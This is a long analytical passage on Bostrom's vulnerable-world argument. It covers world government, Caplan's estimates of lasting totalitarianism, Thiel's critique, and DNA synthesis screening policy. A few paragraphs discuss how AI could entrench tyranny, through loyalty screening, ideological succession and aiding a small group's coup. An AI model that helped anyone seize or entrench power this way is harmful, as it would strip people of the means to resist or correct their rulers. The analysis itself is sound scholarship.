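In 1946, the most powerful country in the world formally proposed that an international body take over its most important military technology. This partly answers the common objection that governments will never surrender so much sovereignty. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that governments become more open to such proposals when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and when international politics seems to be in crisis. Both conditions held in 1946, and people had also seen what the bomb did to two cities. A future danger may come without such a demonstration.

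Later experience is also discouraging. For decades, both superpowers accepted that a nuclear war could destroy them, yet they managed only limited disarmament. Bostrom points out that they could have greatly reduced the risk and saved over ten trillion dollars by getting rid of most of their weapons.

An optimist could answer that the danger wasn't great enough, since each superpower could hope to survive by arming itself, and that a true black ball would remove that hope. Bostrom allows for this but calls it shaky ground for the fate of civilization. A more dangerous technology might also offer a greater reward to any state that stayed out of the agreement. Governments also have to be willing at the same time, and Bostrom warns that by the time one holdout is ready to sign, an earlier supporter may have changed its mind. If an agreement needs 20 states and each is in favor 90% of the time,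 independently of the rest, all 20 are in favor only 12% of the time.

### Enforcement and war

If a great power refused to comply, the authority might have to fight it. Enforcing Baruch's penalties against the Soviet Union could easily have meant another world war. Suppose a war of enforcement has a probability *w* of devastating civilization, and tolerating the violation has a probability *v* of doing so. On that measure alone, enforcement makes sense only if *w* is less than *v*. The value of *w* may be tiny for a war against a small state without nuclear weapons, but for a war against a nuclear power it could be so high that nobody would believe the authority's threat to fight.

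When *v* is close to 1, though, the same reasoning would justify a war with an even chance of devastating civilization. The authority would have to be very sure of its diagnosis before fighting such a war, and diagnoses of this kind are usually uncertain.

The Acheson-Lilienthal approach partly solves this problem. If the authority already owns the dangerous plants, it doesn't have to invade a country to stop it from building them. A government could still seize the plants on its territory, but everyone would know at once, and other states could respond before it had made many bombs. Early warning would replace some enforcement, but only for technologies that need large, conspicuous facilities.

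### One point of failure or many

Bostrom worries that a captured world government would be a single point of failure, with no outside state left to show a better way. The investor Peter Thiel makes this objection much more strongly and regards world government as a threat comparable to the catastrophes it is meant to prevent. A world authority could also become slow and bureaucratic, or drift away from the interests of the people it serves.

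If one lapse anywhere is enough for a pathogen to devastate civilization, the existing order has 193 points of failure, one for each state. If each state's controls had an independent 1% chance of failing, there would be an 86% chance of at least one failure. A single authority with the same 1% chance of failing would be much safer against the pathogen.

The comparison reverses for political failures. If one of 193 governments becomes a tyranny, its people may be able to flee and others may resist it. If a single world government becomes one, there is nowhere to flee and no outside power to resist it. Centralization is therefore safer when any single failure would be fatal, but more dangerous when people can survive a failure as long as some countries escape it. A world authority would have to deal with both kinds of danger.

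### Whose security?

The political scientist Nathan Sears (2020) argues in *Existential security* that policy should protect humankind as a whole, rather than individual states, from the existential threats humans have created. Treating these threats as matters of national security can make them worse, as when each country arms itself against the others. He still gives states a central role alongside global institutions, and relies partly on mutual restraint.

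Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, credit Sears with making explicit what others in the field had left vague, but distrust the result. They draw on securitization theory, an account in international relations of how leaders justify exceptional measures by declaring that something valuable faces an existential threat. It is fairly clear who speaks for a nation under threat, but when the threat is to humanity, somebody has to decide what humanity's interests are, and the most powerful states are the most likely to do so. They fear that "existential security" will in practice mean a global security elite working within the existing hierarchy of states.

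Hobson and Corry also object to treating a risk as though it were a threat. A threat is direct and looming, like an army at the border, while a risk can be distant and uncertain. There is no obvious limit to how many risks one could find, so if mere risks justify emergency powers, the emergency may never end. They regard Bostrom's article as the most dramatic example of where this leads.

That criticism is unfair to Bostrom insofar as it treats his conditional argument as a proposal. It is also somewhat unfair to Sears, since mutual restraint between states is very different from domination by one of them. Hobson and Corry do not explain how else to stop two nuclear powers from racing to strike first, and their article ends with questions for other scholars.

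The warning is sound, and the history of nuclear control supports it. Baruch spoke in humanity's name, but under his plan the United States would keep its bombs until it was satisfied that every other country had complied. Israel, which has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, bombed the nuclear facilities of a member state. The warning applies most strongly to Bostrom's suggestion that a single superpower would be enough. Baruch at least proposed to end every country's veto over punishments, including his own country's, whereas a dominant superpower would in effect be the only country with a veto.

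## The risk of lasting tyranny, and when to build such powers

Bostrom uses "turnkey totalitarianism" to mean a monitoring system that a later ruler could use for repression. He accepts that building one is a risk even if nobody intends to use it that way. The size of that risk depends on how past tyrannies ended, and on whether worldwide surveillance and world government would stop the next one from ending the same way.

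### How totalitarian regimes ended

The economist Bryan Caplan examined the risk of lasting tyranny in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Ćirković. He describes totalitarian regimes as setting out to remake human nature and therefore trying to control almost everything. Ordinary dictatorships have often lasted a long time, but the main totalitarian regimes did not, and Caplan asks whether their short duration was inherent to totalitarianism or just a matter of luck.

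Nazi Germany lasted less than thirteen years because it lost a war. Caplan thinks Hitler faced no serious opposition at home and could have ruled for life with a less aggressive foreign policy. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, but their successors changed course. Khrushchev kept the structure of Stalin's state but killed far fewer people and released most of the slave laborers. Deng Xiaoping in effect privatized Chinese farming. By 1985 the Soviet leadership was running out of reliable veterans of the Stalin years and appointed the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev. He lost control of his moderate reforms, and six years after his appointment the Soviet Union collapsed.

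Caplan attributes these changes to new leaders who were no longer willing to accept the sacrifices the old system required, probably because free countries existed alongside their own. High officials were the most likely to see those countries for themselves, and they could tell that life there was better. Hardship does not explain the changes, since both communist regimes were secure while millions starved, and the reforms began when conditions were comparatively good.

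A regime that isolates itself, as North Korea and communist Albania did, can't borrow ideas from abroad and may fall so far behind that its neighbors can overthrow it at little risk. So a totalitarian state in a partly free world has to choose between exposing its future leaders to foreign influence and growing weak. A totalitarian world government would not face this choice, because it could stagnate for centuries without anyone overtaking it.

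This is a plausible reading of very few cases. Caplan himself says that the collapse of the Soviet bloc basically counts as one observation. A world regime would also have some weaknesses. People could compare it with the past if books about it survived. It would lack the foreign enemies that George Orwell thought helped such regimes keep up their ideological fervor. A province might break away and become freer than the rest. But none of these seems as dangerous to a regime as a rival army or a prosperous neighbor.

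Even a world government that never became totalitarian might treat people worse than national governments do. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* argues that people harmed by its policies could not "vote with their feet". Caplan likewise values competition between governments because it pressures them to treat people well enough that they stay, and shows which policies work.

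### Caplan's probabilities

Caplan estimates the chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He also says how his estimate would change in certain circumstances.

| If this happens | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| No assumption | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents decide how to use it | 3% |
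| The same screening exists, and governments regulate it extensively | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |

Going from many countries to one raises the estimate 250-fold, far more than anything else on the list. The figures also imply, though Caplan doesn't say so, that he puts the chance of the world uniting at roughly 20%. Nearly every future with a totalitarian world government must be one with a single country, so the 5% chance of such a government should be about a quarter of the chance that the world unites.

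Caplan admits that the numbers involve guesswork, but he gives them because calling a risk "serious" doesn't tell others how serious it is. He repeated the 5% figure in a blog post on Econlib (2008), where he warned that turning to world government to handle global catastrophic risks could lead to a greater one.

The 25% figure applies to a full world government. Bostrom's authority would need only a few powers, so the risk from it should be lower, though perhaps not much lower, since it could probably acquire others.

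Bostrom suggested to Caplan, in correspondence, that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present order does. Caplan answers that any world government would begin democratically, and that the danger is what it may become. He makes a similar reply to the writer Robert Wright, who asked whether people would rather lose sovereignty over their freezer, which international inspectors might search for anthrax, or over their life. Wright's comparison assumes that the inspectors will only ever look for anthrax, which Caplan calls best-case thinking.

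### What surveillance and AI would add

Caplan doesn't think better surveillance by itself would make totalitarian regimes last longer. Two-way televisions like those the police use in Orwell's *1984* would make it easier to find dissidents, but the Soviet Union after Stalin kept a whole nation afraid without them, by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. In his view, the real threat to such a regime is a secret skeptic who rises to the top of the party. He therefore worries more about brain scans that could expose skeptics, drugs that make people docile, and medicine that keeps a dictator alive forever.

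I think the High-tech Panopticon belongs on this list. It would record every conversation a future leader had, and an AI could search decades of recordings for signs of doubt. The search would not have to be accurate. False alarms are a serious problem for police looking for one plotter in a million, but a dictator screening future leaders could tolerate rejecting loyal candidates.

Even a crude loyalty test could keep a regime in power for generations longer. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 candidates for high office are secret skeptics, and the test rejects 90 of them along with half of the 900 loyal candidates. The share of skeptics falls from 10% to about 2%. If the regime then picks ten leaders in a row at random from those who are left, the chance that at least one is a skeptic is about 20%, compared with 65% without the test.

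Tyrants also need many people to carry out their orders, and some of those people may refuse. AI could reduce the number of people needed. An accurate Panopticon might need only about 760,000 officers for the whole world, and a ruler who trusted the AI could do without most of them. Bostrom's design has AI and human supervisors watch the officers to prevent abuse, but a tyrant could use the same arrangement to find officers who deliberately ignore violations.

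AI might also help with succession. A system trained to uphold the founder's ideology would not die or abandon that ideology after seeing a richer country. But the ruler would need to be sure that the system had the intended goals, and whoever trained it might end up with the real power.

AI could also help someone seize power in the first place. According to a note in Caplan's chapter, Bostrom suggested in 2006 that a country might use a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology to subjugate the rest of the world. Caplan thought this highly implausible, because modern communications would end the monopoly too soon. His objection is good if a rival needs only the idea, but weaker if the rival must also build large computing facilities, or if AI improves so quickly that a lead of a few months is decisive. Within a single country, a small group in control of the most capable AI could attempt a coup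 with the support of far fewer soldiers and officials than it would otherwise need.

### Would a government use the power well?

Some of Bostrom's critics doubt that a government with these powers would prevent catastrophes. One argues, in the online discussion of *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, that a state with ubiquitous surveillance "need not stop pandemics to stay rich and powerful", and may even create them. The critic gives farm subsidies as an example of how governments behave. Economists have long known that these are wasteful, yet almost every country has them because they benefit a small, politically active group. In a world state, such a group could spread the cost over billions of people, few of whom would notice.

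A government would have to stay in power to prevent catastrophes. That gives even well-meaning rulers a reason to crush dissent, blame unpopular minorities and discourage inventions that might create rival centers of wealth. Such rulers would also want the most destructive weapons for themselves. On this view, a world state would keep looking for technologies that could destroy civilization while making it harder for anyone else to find defenses against them.

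These critics can point to the mass killings by past totalitarian governments. By the estimates Caplan cites, the Soviet Union killed about 20 million civilians, Nazi Germany 25 million and Maoist China 65 million. In Cambodia, only 75% of the population was alive after three years of Khmer Rouge rule. A world government that killed the same share of its population would kill about two billion people, well over Bostrom's threshold for civilizational devastation.

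Defenders can reply that until now hardly anyone except a state has been able to kill millions of people, so the record is weak evidence about a world in which individuals can. Many of the deaths also occurred in wars that a world authority might have prevented. In the same online discussion, another participant answers that strong controls could be temporary and cover only certain activities, so the government would not have to hold on to power at any cost. This would help if someone could make the government give up the powers. National governments have sometimes given up such powers under pressure from courts, voters or rivals, but a world government would have no rivals.

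The farm subsidy example applies more to some vulnerabilities than to others. A pathogen that kills billions could kill the rulers too, so even selfish rulers have a strong reason to stop it. They have less reason to care about a bomb that destroys a distant city. They have the least reason to prevent Type-2b vulnerabilities, where the damage is spread thinly and the people causing it may be their supporters.

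But a government that wants to prevent a disaster can still fail to see it coming. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Caplan explains that people in totalitarian states are afraid to pass on bad news because a warning can sound like disloyalty. He also notes that such regimes can be very effective once they take a problem seriously, as Stalin did when he made the atomic bomb his overriding priority. So a world tyranny might handle known dangers well but unexpected ones badly. That undermines Bostrom's main reason for wanting a general system, which is that targeted measures can't protect against a black ball nobody foresaw.

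### Repression and the people it produces

Surveillance may also increase the number of people who want to destroy civilization, known as the apocalyptic residual. In Ćirković's Ye Wenjie effect, totalitarianism radicalizes a significant part of this group, leading some people to embrace its cult of death and others to lose all empathy for humanity. He fears a vicious circle in which creeping surveillance radicalizes people, who then make even stronger surveillance seem necessary.

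Whether the circle defeats the purpose of surveillance depends on how good the surveillance is. If the system stops a share *c* of attackers but multiplies their number by *g*, it reduces the number who get through only if

*g* × (1 − *c*) < 1.

If repression doubles the number of attackers, a surveillance system that stops half of them provides no net protection. For a system that stops 90%, the number would have to grow tenfold, and for one that stops 99.9%, a thousandfold. The risk of creating more attackers is therefore a strong argument against mediocre surveillance but a weak one against near-perfect surveillance, at least while the system is running. If it broke down for a month, people would be unprotected against all the enemies it had made.

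*The Three-Body Problem*, the novel behind the name, illustrates a worse possibility. The Chinese military needs Ye's scientific ability, so it recruits her to a secret base with a powerful radio antenna, which she uses to contact the aliens. A repressive world government would likewise need talented people to run its surveillance and study dangerous technologies. If its repression turned some of them against humanity and they hid it, they would be much more dangerous than ordinary plotters, because they would know what the system could detect.

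Free societies clearly produce some of these people too. Aum Shinrikyo grew up in democratic Japan and Heaven's Gate in the United States. In the novel itself, as Ćirković notes, Ye's main ally is an American billionaire radicalized by environmentalism. Ćirković also expects totalitarian control to work best against Type-2b vulnerabilities, where many people have to act before serious damage is done, but he fears an increase in Type-1 and Type-2a vulnerabilities.

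### Fear as the road to a world state

Caplan warned in 2008 that exaggerated fears of doomsday could be used to justify a world government that later turned totalitarian. Peter Thiel has since built a theory around this idea. Joe Lonsdale's *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist* quotes him telling the New York Times in 2025 that one-world governance is people's "default political solution" to existential risks. *Peter Thiel Recognizes the Antichrist* (Cannon, 2025) recounts his warning in the same interview that growing fear of such risks could lead to totalitarian rule in the name of safety.

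Thiel puts this in religious terms, but much of the argument doesn't depend on them. In a conversation published by the Hoover Institution (2024), he discusses two novels from around 1900 in which a charismatic leader, the Antichrist, takes over the world. Neither author convincingly explains how the leader does it. Thiel thinks the atomic bomb provides the explanation, because people frightened enough of Armageddon will accept a ruler who promises them "peace and safety".

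Thiel also objects to the slogan "one world or none", the title of a 1946 film about atomic energy. The slogan presents world government as the only alternative to destruction, so people choose it without asking what it would be like. If they thought of both outcomes as disasters, they would look for a third way.

He is less careful about what Bostrom proposes. During the conversation the host, Peter Robinson, reads a quotation from *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* in which Bostrom appears to name "challenges such as nukes, pandemic dangers, techno threats" as problems that require effective global governance. Those words are not in Bostrom's article, where the sentence refers only to problems of international coordination. Robinson also leaves out the word "reliably". The Singju Post's *Transcript of Part II Apocalypse Now* also has the extra words inside the quotation marks, so they are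 probably Robinson's addition rather than a transcription error in one version.

The change makes the claim broader, though only modestly, since Bostrom discusses nuclear weapons and pandemics elsewhere. In his sentence, Bostrom explains why domestic surveillance can't settle conflicts between states, using a nuclear first strike and global warming as examples. He does not claim there that every pandemic or technological threat calls for global governance.

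Thiel's own summary is less accurate. He attributes to Bostrom the idea of forcing people not to have "too diverse a set of views", because diversity might lead a scientist to develop something dangerous. Bostrom lists diverse motives as one of the three features of the present order, but he expects little from attempts to change them and doesn't propose to enforce agreement. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* reports that Thiel names Bostrom among the people who "argue for world government to stop science". Bostrom's view is nearly the opposite, since he thinks surveillance and global governance together would make it "safe to continue scientific and technological development" even in a vulnerable world.

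These errors don't refute Thiel's main point, and Bostrom agrees with part of it, that fear could create the High-tech Panopticon. He expects that people would probably support it as an urgent priority after "easy nukes" had destroyed a few great cities. Thiel worries that the fear might be exaggerated, or that the powers would outlast it.

History suggests that fear alone is not enough to create a world government. The film *One World or None* came out in the same year as the Baruch Plan, which failed, and no world government has formed in eighty years of living with nuclear weapons. Thiel argues that people should worry more about a one-world state than about Armageddon because hardly anyone worries about such a state. This neglect is a good reason to study the risk, but it doesn't make the risk larger, and perhaps few people worry about a world state because none seems likely soon.

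Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, observes that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate him. Thiel co-founded the surveillance company Palantir and has invested in many AI companies, which may give him a motive to oppose regulation but doesn't show that he is wrong. Lichtenberg's more important criticism is that if people who regulate technology are unwittingly serving the Antichrist, nobody can discuss in good faith whether a particular regulation is good. To judge a specific treaty or monitoring system, a reader has to ask how likely the danger is, how likely tyranny is, and which would be worse.

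### Weighing tyranny against devastation

Caplan concedes that if humanity really is doomed without decisive action, a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil. Leaving aside all other costs and benefits, the system is worth its risk only if

*v* × *r* > *t* × *L*.

Here *v* is the chance of devastation without the system, and *r* is the share of that chance the system removes. *t* is the amount the system adds to the chance of lasting tyranny, and *L* is how bad such a tyranny would be compared with devastation, so *L* is 2 if tyranny would be twice as bad.

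As a rough example, if the chance of devastation this century is 10% and a system removes half of it, *v* × *r* is 5%. Caplan's 25% estimate for a united world, spread evenly over a thousand years, is about 3% per century, which can serve as *t*. The system is then worth its risk only if *L* is below about 1.7.

*L* depends mainly on how long the tyranny lasts. Bostrom's minimum for devastation, the death of 15% of people, would mean about 1.23 billion deaths today. If each victim loses 40 years of life, that makes 49 billion years. If life is also 20% worse for the survivors for a decade, that adds the equivalent of 14 billion years, for a total of 63 billion. A tyranny that makes life 20% worse for 8.2 billion people does the equivalent of 1.64 billion years of harm each year, so it takes 38 years to do as much harm as the devastation.

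| Length of the tyranny | *L* | *t* × *L*, when *t* is 3% | Is the system worth its risk (*v* × *r* = 5%)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 years | 0.3 | 1% | Yes |
| 38 years | 1 | 3% | Yes |
| 100 years | 2.6 | 8% | No |
| 1,000 years | 26 | 78% | No |

The break-even point is about 64 years. The thousand-year tyranny Caplan has in mind would be so bad that no value of *v* could justify a system that removed only half the risk. The 20% is a guess. If a tyranny took away half of what makes life worthwhile instead, every *L* in the table would be 2.5 times as large.

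*L* exceeds 1 in the lower rows because people recover from the devastation but not from a tyranny that nobody can overthrow. The survivors of a disaster that kills 15% of humanity can rebuild, and their grandchildren may live as well as people do now. Setting the threshold far below extinction therefore weakens the case for Bostrom's remedy, although it makes his hypothesis more likely to be true.

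The comparison reverses if the catastrophe is extinction, because nobody is left to recover. If a permanent tyranny made every future life 20% worse, it would be a fifth as bad as extinction, so *L* would be 0.2. With the same *r* and *t*, the system would be worth its risk if the chance of extinction this century were above 1.2%. *L* would be above 1 only if life under tyranny were worse than no life at all. Caplan suspects that an eternity of totalitarianism might be that bad.

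Two people could therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about the Panopticon, because one is thinking of a billion deaths and the other of extinction. Each should at least use the same disaster on both sides of the formula, rather than taking *v* from the chance that a billion people die and *L* from a comparison with extinction.

Tyranny and devastation can also cause each other. In the "easy nukes" scenario, the survivors end up in a police state, so preventing devastation would sometimes prevent a tyranny as well. But a tyranny that punished people for bringing bad news might cause a devastation that a free society would have avoided.

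### Now, on standby or after a warning

Bostrom thinks it is unrealistic to wait until a black ball comes into view before building such powers. A system like the High-tech Panopticon would take many years to build and make reliable, but the warning might be very short. In his example, a top laboratory publishes an article, and the following week a blogger looking for readers posts a way for anyone to use the result for mass destruction. Governments would then have hours or days to react. International agreements are slower still, since states have to negotiate the details and overcome opposition at home. If the nature of the danger had to stay secret, many people might never be convinced of it.

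Governments could build the system and use it fully from the start, or build it and keep it on standby. On standby, they would be able to monitor everyone but would use far less than the system's full capacity until an emergency. This would preserve much more privacy, and Bostrom thinks it could be enough to stabilize a Type-1 vulnerability.

A system on standby would have to be very close to a running one, though. For it to start working within hours, everyone would already need a tag, and engineers would already have to have trained and tested the AI on real people's lives. There would be no recordings from before the emergency, so the police might not find somebody who had finished preparing the day before. The discovery that was supposed to trigger the system might also go undetected.

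Somebody would also have to decide when to switch on the surveillance system. A ruler who wanted total surveillance could announce an emergency and say that the details were too dangerous to publish. In the cases Bostrom fears most, the details really would be too dangerous to publish, so the public would have no easy way to tell a real emergency from an invented one.

Bostrom quotes a warning from Julian Sanchez, a writer on privacy, who imagines compulsory cameras in every home that the police may activate only with a warrant. Even if the police obeyed the law scrupulously for many years, he warns, the cameras would be hard to remove, and they would be "too potent a tool of control" if they came into the hands of people who acted out of panic or malice, or who trusted their own judgment too much. Bostrom accepts that a standby system may make oppression more likely. He suggests technical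 safeguards, such as requiring several independent parties to agree before the system can operate.

His more surprising claim is that building the system early might reduce the risk of totalitarianism. Governments that are caught unprepared by a crisis may build something worse in a hurry, and a careful project started in calm times could preempt it. Whether this is right depends on what happens to the careful project when the crisis comes. Let *s* be the chance of such a crisis, and *x* the chance that a system built during one leads to tyranny. If the system already exists, let *k* be the chance that the crisis turns it into a tyranny, and *a* the chance that it becomes one even without a crisis. Building early then reduces the risk of tyranny only if, roughly,

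*a* < *s* × (*x* − *k*).

With a 25% chance of a crisis, a 10% risk from a system built in haste and a 4% risk from one built earlier, the right-hand side is 1.5%. If *a* is 1%, Bostrom is correct. But if the safeguards do little once people panic and *k* is 8%, the right-hand side falls to 0.5%, and building early makes tyranny more likely. If *k* is as large as *x*, building early can't help. Sanchez is in effect warning that *k* is large, because a frightened government would inherit a finished system and could start using it at once.

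Even if early building does raise the risk of tyranny, the protection may be worth it, as Bostrom points out. The question each year is then whether to build now or wait another year. Waiting is a mistake if the vulnerability appears that year and the warning is too short. If *h* is the yearly chance that a devastating vulnerability appears, *w* the chance of a long enough warning, and *b* the tyranny risk that having the system adds each year, building now is better when

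*h* × (1 − *w*) × *r* > *b* × *L*.

Caplan's estimate of 25% over a thousand years gives a *b* of about 0.03%. If *w* and *r* are both one half and the tyranny would last a century, building now makes sense once *h* is above 0.3% a year. For a thousand-year tyranny, *h* would have to be above 3%, which is a very high risk to assign to inventions that nobody has yet described. So the argument for building a general system today holds only if the tyranny would be short, the danger could end humanity, or there is a good reason to think that a black ball is close.

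The American phone records program is a small real-world test of both views. The government began collecting the records after the attacks of September 11, 2001, without the calm that Bostrom recommends, and kept collecting them for more than a decade with few results. This fits his fear of projects started in a crisis and Sanchez's fear that surveillance is hard to dismantle. But Congress did replace the program with a narrower one in 2015, after Edward Snowden, a contractor who had secretly copied thousands of classified files, publicly revealed what the agency was doing. The High-tech Panopticon could make such a disclosure harder, because the tag each person wears around the neck would film the copying.

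## Controls limited to one dangerous field

Bostrom's practical advice is much milder than the High-tech Panopticon, and most people would never notice the controls he suggests. He thinks it may be prudent to begin in the fields where black balls seem most likely to appear, and most of his examples come from biotechnology. He suggests tracking important materials and equipment, requiring suppliers to find out who their customers are, running background checks on workers in certain laboratories, improving whistleblower systems, and detecting outbreaks sooner.

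### How each control works

Laboratories routinely order custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers. Scientists can use it to reconstruct some viruses without a natural sample, so suppliers have good reason to screen orders. They use software to compare each requested sequence with those of known dangerous pathogens and toxins, and they check that the customer is a real person with a legitimate reason to buy. If something looks wrong, an employee asks questions, and the company can refuse the order and report the customer to the police.

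Checking the customer is the expensive part of screening DNA orders. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy paper by staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, cites a study that put the cost at $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance. A typical gene order costs $70 to $210.

Vetting laboratory staff is most useful while only specialists can use a dangerous technique. Bostrom sees that period as a chance for governments to prepare more lasting measures. Excluding even one person can greatly reduce the risk. In a calculation from *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, a single unusually dangerous person among 2,755 cut the median time to catastrophe from 251 years to about four, so a background check that kept that person out would restore nearly all of the lost time.

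Background checks can miss an insider who intends harm. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefense laboratory, mailed the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before he could stand trial.

Governments can also supervise projects. In July 2026 the United States issued a policy on high-risk biological research. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, on the policy's principles: some research is too risky to pursue at all, and researchers, institutions and funders are accountable for evaluating and reporting the rest.

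Benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, are the equipment that most needs tracking. Bostrom would prefer that a few closely monitored companies made DNA for everybody, instead of people being free to buy their own machines. A less restrictive option is to let laboratories own synthesizers with a built-in lock that prevents a job from running until approved screening software has cleared it.

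Whistleblower channels rely on colleagues, who may notice things that would not appear on an order form. Suppose that ten people work near a plotter and each independently has a 10% chance of noticing and reporting something (invented figures). The chance that at least one of them does is 65%, compared with zero if the plotter works alone.

Outbreak detection looks for the disease rather than the attacker, so it works equally well whether the disease comes from a terrorist, a laboratory accident or a bat. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) describes trials of metagenomic testing in hospitals and wastewater. These tests read all the genetic material in a sample, so they can reveal a pathogen nobody was looking for. Fourteen British departments and agencies also use a "Biothreats Radar", which combines government data with public information, and officials relied on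 it during a hantavirus outbreak in 2026.

Early warning is valuable because epidemics grow exponentially. If infections double every three days, detecting the outbreak 30 days sooner means responding when there are about a thousand times fewer cases. The warning helps only if someone acts on it. Britain wants to be able to develop vaccines within 100 days, but at that rate of doubling, a single case spreading unchecked would in theory become more than eight billion in that time. Masks, clean air and isolation would have to slow the spread until the vaccine arrived.

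### What the law requires

The United States has made screening a condition of federal research money. Under a 2024 framework, federally funded life scientists were to buy only from suppliers that screened, but suppliers merely had to attest that they did. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* reports that in May 2025, days after the requirement was due to take effect, President Trump ordered the framework revised or replaced within 90 days. Revising or replacing it took 18 months.

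The new policy, dated November 5, 2026, is much stricter. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), explains the main duties. Certified suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines need the lock described above. A violation can make a researcher ineligible for federal funding for up to five years and can count against the whole institution. That gives colleagues a reason to watch each other, but also a reason not to report violations they see.

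The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Even then, a privately funded laboratory or an individual may buy from a supplier that does not screen. A later president could change the rules, and NIST's work depends on money that Congress may not provide. Bills in both chambers would go further. The one from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require screening by every company that sells to American customers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*.

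Experts' reactions to the policy were mixed. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports that Drew Endy of Stanford called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed it but objected that it exempts shorter orders and customers without federal funding. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that it does not cover the benchtop machines already in laboratories. The policy only encourages manufacturers to buy these machines back or offer trade-ins.

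Britain relies on guidance for screening synthetic nucleic acids. The government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* addresses every supplier and user in the country, and an older anti-terrorism law regulates listed pathogens and toxins. In August 2026, The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reported that ministers were considering a law on screening.

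RAND Europe's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) explains that no law requires screening across the European Union either. Only some companies screen voluntarily. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would make screening mandatory. It was still a proposal in April 2026 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

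China has more suppliers of synthetic DNA than any other country. IFP says the leading Chinese companies have taken significant steps to improve biosecurity. Some belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members in several countries have voluntarily screened orders for more than a decade.

Voluntary screening is weak because the supplier pays for it while the whole world benefits. Suppliers also know of no case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, so the danger can seem remote. Jason Gammack, who runs a company that makes synthetic DNA, wants Congress to act so that safety no longer depends on every supplier choosing it over revenue (Gammack, in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*).

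### Is there a bottleneck?

In the "easy nukes" scenario, regulators have no scarce material to control because glass and metal are everywhere. Real nuclear weapons depend on uranium, which is why the Acheson-Lilienthal report could propose that an international authority own the mines. DNA synthesis is harder to control than uranium but easier than glass and metal.

IFP and its research partners compared more than 200 points at which governments could intervene, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising as synthetic DNA. Almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen requires it. An order for DNA also reveals much more about the buyer's purpose than an order for pipettes. Only about 200 companies worldwide sell gene-length DNA, because making it accurately is difficult.

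Gronvall is less convinced, because scientists can alter DNA in many ways without making it from scratch. IFP itself describes collections of live pathogens as a comparably important place to apply controls. Screening DNA orders would therefore address a real bottleneck but leave other routes to dangerous pathogens open.

Screening synthetic DNA orders would affect far fewer people than the 8.2 billion in the High-tech Panopticon. Sotos counted about 180,000 experienced genetic researchers. If ten times as many people buy synthetic DNA, which is only a guess, screening would affect one person in about 4,500. Checking all 1.8 million of them once would cost about $25 million with human reviewers, while the Panopticon would cost about $1.15 trillion a year. If screening wrongly flagged 0.1% of these customers each year, that would be 1,800 people, compared with about 8 million at the same error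 rate in the Panopticon. The supplier would also see only customers' orders, not their private conversations.

Wastewater testing covers far more people, potentially whole cities, but a sewer sample mixes the waste of thousands of households, so it can show that a disease is present without showing who has it.

### Does one careless supplier defeat it?

Existing screening would not stop a determined buyer. IFP cites a 2025 study suggesting that many suppliers shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate checks. Other researchers disputed its methods, but IFP says several unpublished tests support the study's general conclusion. Some suppliers that claimed to screen did it poorly.

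If a buyer needs only one supplier that doesn't check, it might seem that nothing short of complete coverage would help. IFP rejects this. Its authors worked with the biotechnologist Rocco Casagrande on a model of a buyer who does not know which companies screen, and who risks being reported at each attempt. A simplified version shows how this works. Let *C* be the share of suppliers that screen, *E* the share of dangerous orders that a screening supplier catches, and *q* the chance that a buyer whose order is caught is arrested or gives up. If buyers choose suppliers at random and otherwise keep trying, the chance that they eventually obtain the DNA is

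(1 − *CE*) / (1 − *CE*(1 − *q*)).

The table assumes that *E* is 90%, which is close to IFP's goal for 2030, and that *q* is 50%, which is invented.

| Suppliers that screen | First order succeeds | Buyer eventually succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 90% |
| 50% | 55% | 71% |
| 80% | 28% | 44% |
| 100% | 10% | 18% |

Each additional supplier that screens lowers the final figure more than the last. Raising the share of suppliers that screen from 20% to 50% lowers the figure by 19 points, and raising the share from 50% to 80% lowers it by 27. In the fuller model, too, patchy screening has almost no benefit, and the benefit rises quickly only above 50 or 60%. IFP therefore aims to have more than 80% of suppliers screening by 2030.

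Reaching that target without China would be impossible. By IFP's count, 33% of suppliers of gene-length DNA are in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the European Union. Laws that covered every American and European supplier would reach 36%, and adding China would bring this to 69%. The rest would have to come from other countries or from companies that screen voluntarily. (These are shares of companies, not of sales.)

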